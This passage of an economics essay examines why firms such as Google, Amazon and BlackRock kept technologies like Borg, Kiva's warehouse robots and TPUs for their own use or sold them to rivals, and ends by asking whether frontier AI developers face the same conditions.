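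An in-house tool can also leave out whatever its users don't need. Chang and colleagues originally planned to let Bigtable change several rows together, so that either all the changes happen or none do. A bank needs this when it moves money between two accounts. They left the feature out because Google had no immediate use for it, and later found that most of Google's applications needed to change only one row at a time. Customers used to ordinary databases would have expected the feature from the start.

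Borg would have needed even more work before customers could use it. Its configuration language had about 230 settings because Google's first priority was helping its largest internal users get the most from their machines. Other teams had built tools around Borg, each with its own conventions, and engineers had to learn several configuration languages. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (2016), an article by Google engineers, calls the result somewhat ad hoc. New employees could learn the system from colleagues, but customers would have needed manuals, training and technical support.

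Google seems to have kept its software closed at least as much to avoid the cost and distraction of making a product as to stay ahead in search. Some observers later suggested the second motive, and High Scalability's *Paper*, a blog post about the Borg article, said that secrecy had been a competitive advantage. This is plausible, since Google's rivals in search had the same problems of scale. But a company determined to keep its methods from rivals would not have published so much about GFS, MapReduce and Bigtable.

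### Publishing the papers and keeping the code

The best-known system that outsiders built from Google's papers is Hadoop, which is open source and modeled on MapReduce and GFS. The Next Platform credits it to Yahoo, a Google rival. According to The Paper Trail's *The Google File System* (2008), it was already well known that Hadoop's file system closely followed Google's. Hadoop became the standard way for companies to process large amounts of data. nazquadri.dev's *The Two Papers That Created Big Data* credits the GFS and MapReduce papers, which total 28 pages, with starting a multi-billion-dollar industry.

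A trading firm could not have published its methods as Google did, because its profit shrinks once a rival has the same signal. But Yahoo's use of Hadoop did not make Google's index more expensive to build. Google would lose only if Yahoo used its savings to improve its search engine and won over users or advertisers. A method that lowers costs is therefore much safer to reveal than one that predicts prices, although revealing it to a direct competitor still carries some risk.

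Google also stayed ahead for years after publishing papers about its systems. Verma and colleagues noted in 2015 that YARN, the part of Hadoop that assigns work to machines, used much the same scheme as MapReduce had used with Borg since about 2008. YARN's central manager had only recently become able to survive a failure. A reader of The Next Platform who had used both Google's systems and Hadoop called Hadoop's performance "atrocious" in comparison. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with Hadoop's developers having worked from Google's papers without its code.

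Google published a paper on Borg about 11 years after it began using the system, compared with less than two years for MapReduce and Bigtable. The delay did not stop others from building similar software. Microsoft described its own system in 2007, Alibaba had been running one since 2009, and by 2015 Facebook and Twitter had systems that Verma and colleagues described as Borg-like. Large internet companies all had the same problem, and some of their engineers may have brought ideas from Google. Capable rivals probably learned little from the Borg paper when it appeared.

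The policy's main drawback was that Google lost control of the standard. Programmers outside Google learned Hadoop, and companies wrote programs for it that were incompatible with Google's own system. The Next Platform argued in 2016 that Google's approach had backfired, and that its software costs might rise because it could not easily switch to Hadoop. The reader who had used both systems replied that Google would never want to switch. Both have a point. Google had no reason to run its search engine on slower software, but the cloud customers it later hoped to attract were likely to have programs written for Hadoop.

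Many companies clearly wanted what Google had, and Google earned nothing directly from Hadoop, but the business it missed may not have been huge. Hadoop is free, so the companies around it have to make their money from support, services and related products. Google would have had to build that kind of business from scratch and take engineers away from search to make its software work elsewhere.

Selling the code would also have put search profits at risk. Suppose Google earned $5 billion a year from search and could earn another $50 million from selling MapReduce. If the code helped competitors enough to reduce search profits by 1 percent, the loss would cancel the gain. Google could have refused to sell to search companies, but with many copies in circulation, one might well have reached them anyway. Keeping the code was a sensible choice in the mid-2000s, unless the software business would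 have been very large.

Publishing brought some benefits in return. One engineer who joined Google in 2006 later said that the MapReduce paper had inspired the move and that they would otherwise have become a quant on Wall Street. One story doesn't show how much the papers helped with recruiting, but engineers like to work with people whose work they admire. The papers also advertised products that Google had not yet thought of selling. Google's cloud blog announced an award for the Bigtable paper in *Bigtable paper earns the SIGOPS 2016 Hall of Fame Award* (Kestelyn and Brukman, 2016). Brukman was the product manager for Cloud Bigtable, a version that outside customers could pay to use.

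Google might have done better to release a free, working version of MapReduce along with the paper. Outsiders would then have built on Google's design and stayed compatible with it. But MapReduce was of little use without GFS and a scheduler, so Google would have had to release those too or write replacements.

### Kubernetes

In 2014 Google tried something close to this with Kubernetes, a new open-source system for running programs across many machines. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* gives two reasons for the change. Outside developers were becoming interested in containers, which package a program with the files it needs and limit how much of a machine it can use. Google also had a growing business renting out computing power, which it had lacked when it built Borg.

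Many of Borg's engineers also developed Kubernetes. They wrote a new system instead of cleaning up Borg, and their changes show how much an internal tool can differ from a product. For example, all the programs on a Borg machine share one network address, so Borg gives each program a numbered port, which can change whenever the program restarts. Google could write its own software to handle this, but ordinary web servers use a fixed port, usually 80. Kubernetes gives each group of containers its own address, so customers can run the software they already have.

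Borg also grouped copies of a program into numbered lists, which made it awkward to manage a service made up of several programs. Engineers got around this by putting extra information in job names and writing tools to decode it. Kubernetes instead lets users attach any labels they like, such as "test version" or "payments", and select everything with a given label. It also uses a consistent format for its commands, so a developer who has learned one part can more easily learn the rest.

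Security was another difference. Most programs on a Borg machine belong to Google and have fairly light barriers between them. A cloud provider needs stronger barriers because it has to assume that some customers will try to attack others. Google already ran customers' software inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and Borg ran those virtual machines alongside Google's own programs. Cloud customers were therefore paying to use machines that Borg managed, but they did not receive Borg itself.

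Giving Kubernetes away could still make money for Google. The Next Platform thought that companies using Kubernetes in their own data centers would be more likely to rent extra capacity from Google, which offered a ready-made Kubernetes service. Google's engineers confirm the connection with the cloud business. The Next Platform also inferred that Google wanted to avoid a repeat of Hadoop. A competing open-source system called Mesos was already available, and Google had encouraged its development at Berkeley. If Mesos had become the standard, Google's software would again have been the incompatible one.

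The plan had a weakness. Kubernetes also runs on other companies' clouds, so customers who moved to Google could also leave easily, and Google had to win their business with its prices and service. Google kept using Borg for its own work, and in 2016 its engineers still described Borg as the company's main internal system because of its scale, range of features and extreme robustness.

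## Denying technology to rivals: Amazon's purchase of Kiva

Several large retailers were already using Kiva Systems' warehouse robots when Amazon bought the company in 2012 and then stopped selling the robots. Google, by contrast, took nothing away from other companies when it kept Borg to itself. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm cuts rivals off from an input they need, for example by buying the supplier. Amazon's rivals did lose a supplier, but it is less clear that Amazon bought Kiva for that reason.

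### How Kiva's customers lost their supplier

In an ordinary warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect the items in each order. Kiva's robots brought the shelves to the workers instead. A low robot drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a station, where a worker took out the item. The robot then put the shelves back wherever suited the system best (Tobe, 2016, *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems*). Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, said warehouses could handle two to four times as many orders per hour this way (FIU Discovery Lab, *Amazon Acquires Robot-Coordinated Order Fulfillment Company Kiva Systems For $775 Million*).

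Kiva's customers included Gap, Staples, Saks, Office Depot, Crate and Barrel, and Walgreens (Chain Store Age, *Amazon to buy Kiva Systems for $775 million*, 2012). Zappos and Quidsi, two online retailers that Amazon had bought, also used Kiva's robots, so Amazon had probably examined them closely before it made an offer.

Amazon announced in March 2012 that it would buy Kiva for $775 million in cash, and said it looked forward to supporting Kiva's growth. According to Tobe, Kiva said it would keep selling to other retailers. Some people in the industry assumed it would. MHL News' *Amazon's Kiva Acquisition is Self Defense* (2012) discussed Amazon's competitors as potential customers, and quoted a consultant who thought few retailers would reject the best system just because Amazon owned it.

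But Kiva stopped advertising, and the trade press heard of no new customers. In March 2014 a senior manager said that Amazon had reviewed the policy and would keep supplying only itself, according to SCDigest's *Amazon will not Make Kiva Systems Available to General Market* (2014). He said the company would look at the question again in a couple of years. (Bacidore (2014), in *Amazon's Acquisition of Kiva Systems' Robots Leaves a Precarious Situation*, reported the same month that Amazon would offer the technology to selected partners, but nothing seems to have come of this.)

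In April 2015 Amazon changed Kiva's name to Amazon Robotics and stopped supporting its outside customers. Rather than sell robots to businesses that wanted the technology, Amazon encouraged them to pay it to store and ship their goods from its own warehouses.

Existing customers had problems even before then. Peter Smith, an executive at VF International, complained on SCDigest's website in July 2014 that Amazon would sell parts for his robots but not replacement robots, contrary to what his company had been told. Quiet Logistics, which shipped online orders for retailers such as Zara and Bonobos, had built its business and software around Kiva's robots. TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* reports that Amazon told the firm in 2014 that it would lose the robots when its agreement expired. Its co-founder Bruce Welty told the Star Tribune that he had once warned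 his board, almost as a joke, about what would happen if Amazon bought Kiva.

### What Amazon gained

Amazon used 15,000 Kiva robots in 10 US warehouses during the 2014 holiday season, according to DC Velocity's *Kiva Systems to be renamed Amazon Robotics*. It had about 30,000 by the end of 2015 and more than 200,000 by around 2020. In mid-2025 it deployed its millionth robot, in Japan, according to midian182's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*.

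The latest robot count, from October 2026, is still given only as more than a million. Most of them move things around, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up goods or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms this year.

Dave Clark, who ran Amazon's worldwide operations, estimated that the Kiva robots cut operating expenses by about 20 percent. Deutsche Bank estimated that they saved $22 million for each new warehouse and that Amazon could save another $2.5 billion by installing them in the 100 or so centers that still lacked them in 2016. None of these estimates is a controlled measurement. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500000 humans with robots* (2025) reported that the New York Times had obtained internal documents projecting that further automation would save about 30 cents on each item by 2027.

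If Deutsche Bank's estimate was roughly right, the savings at 35 warehouses would have covered the price of Kiva. Amazon could therefore have made a good return on the purchase without harming its rivals.

### The commitment problem

Amazon could instead have paid Kiva to promise not to supply anyone else. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) explains why such a promise is worth little and why buying the supplier works better.

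In the earlier example, a firm earns 100 as the only user of a technology, while two competing users earn 35 each. Suppose a robot maker with no shops of its own sells one retailer exclusive use for 100. If a second retailer then offers 35 for the same kind of robot, the robot maker gains by accepting, since it has already collected the 100. The first retailer now earns only 35 from robots that cost it 100, so it loses 65.

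The first retailer expects this and will pay at most 35, as will the second. The robot maker collects 70 in total, even though it is the only supplier of something worth 100 to a retailer that has it exclusively. It would earn more if it could commit to selling to only one retailer.

Now suppose the first retailer owns the robot maker. Like the sole owner in the earlier example, it would lose more by selling to a rival than the rival could pay, so it refuses. The merger raises the two firms' combined profit from 70 to 100 by removing the incentive to make the second sale.

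This answers an old objection to the idea of foreclosure. Chicago school economists and lawyers argued that a supplier with a monopoly gains no extra market power by merging with a customer, because the supplier can already collect the only monopoly profit there is. In Hart and Tirole's model, the supplier cannot collect it because its customers don't trust it to limit its sales to their competitors. In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) compare the supplier to an inventor with a valuable patent. Nobody will pay much for a license if the inventor can then license everyone else.

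In this simple example, the second retailer loses nothing from the merger because the robot maker was already taking the retailer's entire profit of 35. Shoppers lose because there is less competition to keep prices down. Kiva's real customers presumably kept some of the savings from their robots, so they lost too.

A contract could in principle keep technology from rivals without a merger, but Hart and Tirole point out that the buyer may be unable to check what the supplier ships, and that courts have been hostile to contracts that shut out competitors. Customers outside the industry may also pass the product on. This would have been a serious problem with Kiva, because if it had promised to sell to no other retailer but kept supplying logistics companies, Quiet Logistics could have gone on using the robots to ship Zara's clothes.

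Once rivals can buy a substitute, even a somewhat worse one, refusing to sell no longer stops them from automating, so the technology's owner has less reason to refuse. Hart and Tirole show that the owner does better by slightly undercutting the other supplier and making the sale itself, while still limiting how much it supplies.

Owning a supplier can also drive away outside customers. Bacidore wrote that some businesses did not want to finance a competitor by buying from Amazon. Rey and Tirole suggest that AT&T separated from its equipment business in 1995 partly because the regional phone companies that bought its equipment were about to become its competitors.

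### How long the robots were hard to replace

Start-ups were ready to replace Kiva in American warehouses by 2016, about four years after the purchase. Welty and his business partner couldn't find another supplier, so they founded Locus Robotics. By December 2015 Locus had its own robot (Siegel, 2015, *How Locus Robotics invented its own robot*). Former Kiva executives started 6 River Systems, which the e-commerce software company Shopify bought for $450 million in 2019.

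Locus built its first robot less than two years after Amazon's warning, so the technology itself probably does not explain the four-year delay. Investors had little reason to finance a competitor while Kiva might still return to the market. Kiva's early statement that it would keep selling may have given Amazon some extra time, intentionally or not.

Many of the new robots worked differently from Kiva's, partly because of patents. Locus's robots accompanied workers and took the picked items to a packing station, rather than carrying shelves to the workers, which reduced walking but did not eliminate it. Closer substitutes existed abroad. Tobe described the system made by GreyOrange, an Indian company that already served the online retailer Flipkart, as strikingly similar to Kiva's. Swisslog sold a system in Europe that also lifted and moved shelves, although its robots had to follow white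 lines on the floor.

Amazon's purchase of Kiva clearly created an opening for new suppliers, because it left Kiva's customers with money to spend and nobody to buy from. A robotics analyst exaggerated in telling TechTarget that the entire autonomous robot sector existed because of the purchase, since several companies in the sector were already selling robots to hospitals and factories.

Amazon's advantage lasted longer than the shortage. In 2016, Walmart, Target and Macy's still had no widespread robotic systems in their warehouses. One analyst estimated that Amazon had nearly half of the world's mobile robots around 2020, after substitutes had been on sale for several years. Some of that lead came from denying rivals the robots, and some from Amazon's willingness to install them faster than anyone else. We can't separate the two without knowing how many robots the other retailers would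 have bought from Kiva. Although they could buy Kiva's robots before 2012, most had not done so on a large scale.

### Did Amazon want to hurt its rivals?

On the day Amazon announced the purchase, The Next Web (2012) suggested that Amazon might keep the technology from competitors, but also that it might want the machines because it had trouble staffing its warehouses. Amazon had warned of this staffing problem in its annual report for 2011.

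The manager who spoke to SCDigest in 2014 gave the simpler explanation that Amazon's own warehouses used all the robots Kiva could make. The figures support this. Amazon had about 1,500 robots in each of its 10 robotic warehouses that year and was building more than a dozen new US centers a year. Equipping the new centers alone would have taken at least 18,000 robots a year, but Amazon's total grew by only about 15,000 in 2015. Older warehouses and those abroad could have used many more.

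While robots were scarce, selling them to outsiders would have cost Amazon the savings from using them itself. Deutsche Bank estimated those savings at $22 million per warehouse, which works out to about $15,000 per robot. A retailer that saved no more per robot than Amazon had no reason to outbid it. Renaissance had much the same reason to remove Medallion's outside investors.

Hart and Tirole model this situation in a variant they call "scarce supplies", in which a buyer merges with a supplier to secure limited output that might otherwise go to competitors. The competitors are still worse off, and may even leave the industry, so the harm to them does not prove that harm was the purpose. SCDigest's editor, Dan Gilmore, thought that Amazon had mainly wanted to secure Kiva's capacity, but that keeping the robots from competitors was probably no coincidence.

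Amazon's treatment of customers who were not its rivals is more informative. Before the purchase, Kiva had been trying to sell to distributors of health care products, a market of little interest to Amazon at the time. Amazon dropped this market too, which suggests that it was short of robots or attention. If it had only wanted to hurt other retailers, it could have kept selling to these distributors, unless it feared that they would resell the robots. However, Amazon also reportedly refused to sell replacement robots to existing customers, which suggests that it did want to deny the technology to rivals, since a few robots for VF would hardly have delayed its own plans. The evidence for this refusal is one customer's complaint.

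The shortage is also a weaker explanation for later years. Amazon added roughly 800,000 robots between 2020 and mid-2025, about 160,000 a year, and could surely have spared a few thousand. But by then other suppliers were selling substitutes, so refusing to sell did much less to hold rivals back. The work of turning the robots into a product may explain the later years better than either motive. The SCDigest manager said that Kiva had to rewrite all its software to fit Amazon's systems. Like Borg, the robots had become an internal tool that would need a lot of work before outsiders could use it.

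Amazon probably stopped selling the robots mainly because it needed them itself, with the harm to rivals a welcome side effect. Internal records from 2012 to 2015 could show whether this is right. If Amazon justified the $775 million price by savings in its own warehouses, that would support this explanation. If it counted on higher costs at other retailers, or turned down profitable outside orders while Kiva had spare capacity, that would be good evidence that it meant to deny rivals the technology.

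Amazon may yet stop keeping its robotics in-house. In April 2026 it told shareholders that it would explore building robotics for other industrial and consumer customers where its scale gave it an advantage.

### How competition law treats a withdrawal

A legal challenge could have come when Amazon bought Kiva or when it stopped selling the robots, but the rules are not very clear in either case. Hovenkamp (2021) notes that US antitrust law has unifying doctrines for mergers and agreements between competitors, but no similar consensus on relationships between suppliers and buyers.

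Hart and Tirole advise authorities to look hardest at mergers that involve large or efficient firms and significantly harm rivals, and to worry less when the merging firms have mostly traded with each other. By this standard the Kiva purchase deserved a close look, because Kiva had many outside customers and hardly any competition. Hart and Tirole also recognize that a merger can encourage investment, because a supplier that depends on a few powerful buyers may hesitate to expand. Amazon's expansion to a million robots could be an example.

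A refusal to sell is harder to challenge because firms can usually choose their customers, but courts have made exceptions for inputs that competitors cannot cheaply duplicate. In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of railroads that controlled a key bridge at St. Louis and excluded others from it. In *Otter Tail* (1973), it required a power company to supply other companies.

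*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is closer to the Kiva case because it involved ending an existing arrangement. The owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint pass with a competitor that owned a fourth, and lost the resulting lawsuit. But the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that *Aspen* was at or near the limit of what the law forbids. European law is somewhat more favorable to the excluded firm. Rey and Tirole note that since *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice has not required proof that a refusal may drive a competitor out of the market.

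Kiva's customers would have had trouble showing that the robots were essential. Most large retailers managed without them, and start-ups developed alternatives within a few years. Kiva also had patents, and Rey and Tirole think courts are unlikely to force a patent holder to share its technology.

Even winning a lawsuit against Amazon might not have helped its rivals much. A court could have ordered Amazon to sell robots to everyone on the same terms, but Rey and Tirole warn that such rules can keep prices high. A supplier that must treat all buyers alike cannot secretly give a later buyer a better deal, so the rule helps it commit to high prices. The lawsuit might also have taken longer than Locus took to build a robot.

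## Why some firms began selling what they had reserved

Amazon keeps its warehouse robots for its own use, but it rents computing power to almost anyone, including Netflix, which competes with Amazon's video service. Google and BlackRock (the world's largest asset manager) also sell technology to direct competitors after once using it mainly in-house. All three businesses have kept growing. A sole owner usually loses by supplying a rival, so these cases must differ in some way.

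### Google's AI chip

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip for neural networks. Google had discussed special chips for its data centers since 2006, but the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on the spare capacity of its ordinary machines. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), this changed in 2013, when Google forecast that it would have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day, because speech recognition ran on neural networks. Its engineers designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, and Google was using it by 2015.

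A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. The first TPU had 65,536 small multipliers in a square grid. Numbers flowed through the grid from one multiplier to the next, so the chip didn't have to keep fetching them from memory. The chip also used eight-bit whole numbers, which are less precise than the numbers other chips normally used but usually good enough for running a finished network. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy.

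Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) from the same data centers, using six programs that represented 95 percent of Google's demand for running neural networks. The TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times faster and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The engineers turned off a setting that could have raised the Nvidia chip's clock speed by about half, which slightly favored the TPU but could not account for a 15-fold gap.

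In 2018 Google began renting TPUs to its cloud customers. Customers could run programs on the chips, but the chips stayed in Google's buildings, where nobody else could take them apart. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2025), TPUs continued to do mostly Google's own work. Google also kept some excellent software tools for its own engineers, which made the chips harder for outsiders to use well.

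The first very large outside order came from Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) announced in October that the company would use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them for about $10 billion through the chip company Broadcom and rent the other 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion. That works out to about $25,000 per chip sold and $70,000 per chip rented, though the rent also covers buildings and electricity.

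In February 2026, Meta agreed to rent TPUs for several billion dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). On April 6, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Anthropic would get several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Later that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company would start delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centers.

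Google does not publish its TPU revenue. Its cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier, and had more than 100 significant TPU customers, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Google called TPU system sales a meaningful contributor to that growth, but most of the revenue still came from its ordinary cloud services. Hardware sales should matter much more in 2027, when a Morgan Stanley analyst expects them to bring in $84 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

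### Why Google sells chips to its rivals

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said Google was selling its chips partly because some customers, such as trading firms, wanted them in their own data centers. He also cited economies of scale from higher volume, which help Google invest in the next generation.

The second and third reasons come from the large fixed cost of designing a chip. Suppose a new generation costs $3 billion to design and Google needs a million chips for itself. The design cost is then $3,000 per chip. If outsiders buy another million, it falls to $1,500, and Google also earns a profit on each sale.

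Trading firms are the safest customers for Google's TPUs. Hudson River Trading uses them, and nothing it does with them will take users away from Google's search engine or Gemini. Selling to Anthropic is harder to justify, because Google's chips are helping a competitor build better models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third went to serving customers. Most of the rest went into research and development.

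The best explanation for Google's sale of TPUs to Anthropic is that Anthropic could get computing power elsewhere. It already used Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips alongside TPUs. Suppose Google would earn 30 by selling a rival all the chips it wants, but would lose 40 because the rival's models improve. Google should refuse if it is the only supplier. But if the rival could do nearly as well with other companies' chips, Google might lose 36 even without selling, so selling would earn it 30 and lose it only 4 more. This is close to Hart and Tirole's result that an owner should make the sale itself once rivals have a substitute.

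Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it recovers some of what it loses to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company. But according to Patel and colleagues, Google accepted no voting rights and a 15 percent cap on its stake, so it would recover at most 15 cents of each dollar of value it lost to Anthropic.

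Selling TPUs can help even rivals that don't buy any. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs instead. Nvidia, not Google, lost that revenue, but cheaper chips still make OpenAI a stronger rival to Google. OpenAI has since said it plans to buy TPUs as well, according to a newsletter by the commentator Michael Parekh.

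### What selling a scarce chip costs

Google doesn't have enough TPUs for everyone who wants them. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," said the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, described researchers who felt they were losing computing power to paying customers. Andrew Dai, then at Google, noticed that Gemini couldn't identify from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power there to work on the problem, so he left and founded a company to do so.

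Google's managers say AI development comes first. Pichai told investors in April that they begin with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needs to train its models. Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* shows them giving the same answer in July. Both accounts could be true, since Gemini may well get enough chips while smaller and more speculative projects wait. If so, much of what Google loses by selling is research that never happens, which is very hard to measure.

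The queue also has causes other than outside sales. Dai said a large training run in 2024, a year before the big Anthropic deal, stopped some research projects for about three months. Cloud customers face shortages too. Pichai said Google's cloud revenue in early 2026 would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argued in August 2026 that Google's sales of its TPU chips had cost it its place among the leading AI developers. They estimated that more than 20 percent of all TPUs shipped from July 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, on top of those Anthropic rents. Google's models had fallen behind, and the company had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. But three DeepMind engineers quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the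 unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed the delays on Google's neglect of AI coding.

Kan and colleagues put the odds of Google regaining the lead at zero. By December, Gemini 4 was one of the strongest public models, so chip sales had not ruined Google's AI research, though they may have slowed it.

Amazon faced a similar shortage with its Kiva robots and kept them all. Google, unlike Amazon, may not have been able to use every chip it could get. Patel and colleagues identified electric power as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, and a chip in a customer's data center doesn't use Google's power. This argument became weaker in July 2026, when Google was delivering chips to outsiders while renting computing capacity from other companies. Alphabet's finance chief said that month that Google would rent more capacity while it built its own, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts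 shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

### Amazon Web Services

In 2011, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, called it a myth that Amazon Web Services (AWS) began by renting out extra computers Amazon had bought for the Christmas rush. He said that AWS would have used up the retail business's spare capacity within two months of launching. The popular story also describes a strange business, because Amazon would have needed the computers back every November, when many of its customers were also at their busiest.

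AWS grew out of problems with Amazon's own software. In the early 2000s, its programmers often spent months setting up storage and servers before they could start on a new feature. Executives realized that other companies probably had the same problem. In 2003 two Amazon engineers, Chris Pinkham and Benjamin Black, proposed standardizing the company's servers and suggested that Amazon could also rent virtual servers to outsiders. Amazon launched its storage service, S3, in March 2006 and its server rental service, EC2, that August.

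So AWS is not quite a case of a firm releasing technology it had kept in-house. Pinkham's team wrote EC2 for outside customers, and Amazon's own shopping site didn't finish moving its web servers to it until November 2010. Before EC2, Amazon had kept in-house its experience of running a very large website. Because Amazon started with a new product, it avoided most of the work Google would have faced in turning Borg into a product.

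AWS had about $129 billion of revenue in 2025 and earned more than half of Amazon's operating profit. It is unlikely to have cost Amazon's retail business anywhere near that much. Competing retailers could already buy their own servers or rent them from a hosting company. Renting from Amazon was cheaper and easier, but it didn't give them Amazon's warehouses, delivery network or customers. Netflix finished moving its streaming service to AWS in 2016, and it still competes with Amazon mainly on its selection of films and shows.

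Some of Amazon's competitors avoided its cloud service, AWS. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that Walmart had told some of its technology suppliers not to run their software for Walmart on AWS. But Walmart was only one of millions of potential customers, so Amazon could easily do without it.

### BlackRock's Aladdin

BlackRock built Aladdin to track the risks in its own investments. Larry Fink, who co-founded the firm in 1988, had recently headed a bond-trading group at the bank First Boston that lost about $100 million when interest rates moved unexpectedly. Aladdin records everything an investor owns and estimates what would happen to it if, for example, interest rates rose by one percentage point. It also handles trades and paperwork.

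BlackRock's first outside clients paid for its analysis rather than for its Aladdin software. In 1994 General Electric hired BlackRock to value the mortgage bonds of Kidder Peabody, GE's troubled investment bank. In 2000 BlackRock set up a separate business to sell Aladdin and related services. In 2020 the Financial Times reported that users included Vanguard and State Street's fund business, BlackRock's two largest competitors, as well as insurers, pension funds and Apple.

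BlackRock's revenue from technology services and subscriptions was about $2 billion in 2025, including revenue from Preqin, a data company it bought that year. The rest of the firm brought in about $22 billion. If we ignore the cost of running Aladdin, selling it would leave BlackRock worse off only if doing so helped competitors take more than about 9 percent of that other revenue.

Selling its risk software to competitors seems unlikely to hurt BlackRock much. Unlike a trading signal, an estimate of how much a fund would lose if interest rates rose is just as useful when a competitor has one too. BlackRock's main products also include index funds, whose customers care mostly about low fees and easy trading, so better risk reports don't make a competitor much more of a threat. Competitors can also buy similar software elsewhere, and State Street bought one of the suppliers, Charles River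 Development, in 2018.

Selling Aladdin widely could still hurt BlackRock in a crisis. If many large investors rely on the same risk estimates, they may try to sell the same assets at once, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. BlackRock usually answers that clients choose their own assumptions and make their own decisions. This is fair, but clients who see the same warning may still react in the same way.

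### When selling becomes the better choice

All three owners could spread a large fixed cost over more users by selling, but this helps only when the technology works about as well for the hundredth user as for the first. Medallion's signals don't meet that condition, so Renaissance couldn't usefully spread its research costs by sharing them. Risk reports and virtual servers do meet it, but chips meet it only if the factory can make enough of them.

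The three owners also had many potential customers outside their own markets, so they could earn a lot without helping a competitor. Once they had built a product for those customers, selling it to competitors as well cost little extra. Google fits this pattern least well, because in spring 2026 demand for TPUs outside its own cloud still came mostly from a few large buyers, and the most important of them, Anthropic, is a direct rival.

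Substitutes gave Amazon and Google different reasons to sell. Amazon's competitors could always run their own servers, so refusing to rent to them would have protected very little. The alternatives to Google's TPUs have been getting better. Nvidia has long sold powerful chips to anyone, and IEEE ComSoc describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all developed their own. If these chips improve enough, Google will find it harder to charge high prices for TPUs, which is a good reason to sell them now.

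Waiting to sell also has a drawback, because few outsiders learn to use a technology while its owner keeps it in-house. An executive at Nebius, which rents out AI chips, told The Information that 99 percent of the demand it saw was for Nvidia's GPUs. The few people who asked about TPUs had often worked at Google. Nebius and two similar companies said they had no plans to offer TPUs soon, although all three depend heavily on Nvidia, so they were not neutral. Google had made much the same mistake with MapReduce, which it kept in-house while programmers elsewhere learned Hadoop.

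Customers can also improve a product by finding faults and asking for features that the owner's staff would never have needed. Amazon has often said that about 90 percent of what AWS builds comes from customer requests, though that claim also helps it sell AWS. None of these cases shows how much the technology improved because outsiders used it. Customer feedback probably matters less than the other causes.

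Selling worked for Google, Amazon and BlackRock, but EMI sold its scanner and lost the market to companies that copied it. Other firms that regretted selling are probably less well known. EMI, however, was selling the technology that made it special, while the three successful firms each sell one layer of their technology and keep another.

| Owner | What it sells | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU systems, time on TPUs and Gemini's answers | Gemini's trained parameters and some internal software tools |
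| Amazon | Computing and storage | Its warehouse robots and the software that runs its shop |
| BlackRock | Risk reports and trading software | Its own investment research and models |

Firms that sell some of their technology usually keep the part that is closer to what their own customers pay for. BlackRock's investors pay it to manage money, and Amazon's shoppers want the right goods to arrive quickly. Google's position is less secure because the computing power it sells is one of the main things an AI developer needs to build a better model. Google can release more of its internal software at any time, but it can't easily take back the chips it has promised to Anthropic under long contracts.

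## Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, and it sells access to its Claude models much as Google rents out those chips. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the trained parameters stay on computers that Anthropic controls. OpenAI and Google also sell access to their best models this way, so the leading AI developers already keep their technology and sell its output.

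AI developers that sell access to their best models are similar to Renaissance before 2005, when outsiders still had money in its Medallion fund. A developer would be following Renaissance if it stopped selling access to its best model and used the model only in its own business. Whether this would be profitable depends on the same conditions as in the older cases.

Selling output is riskier for an AI developer than it was for Renaissance, though, because a customer can use a model's answers to run a competing business or train a competing model.

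### Which customers are rivals?

An AI model that could predict prices would be a poor product to sell. In Kyle's model of informed trading, a developer that sold its predictions to ten trading firms could collect at most 57 percent of what a single firm could earn if it alone had them, even if the ten firms handed over all their profit.

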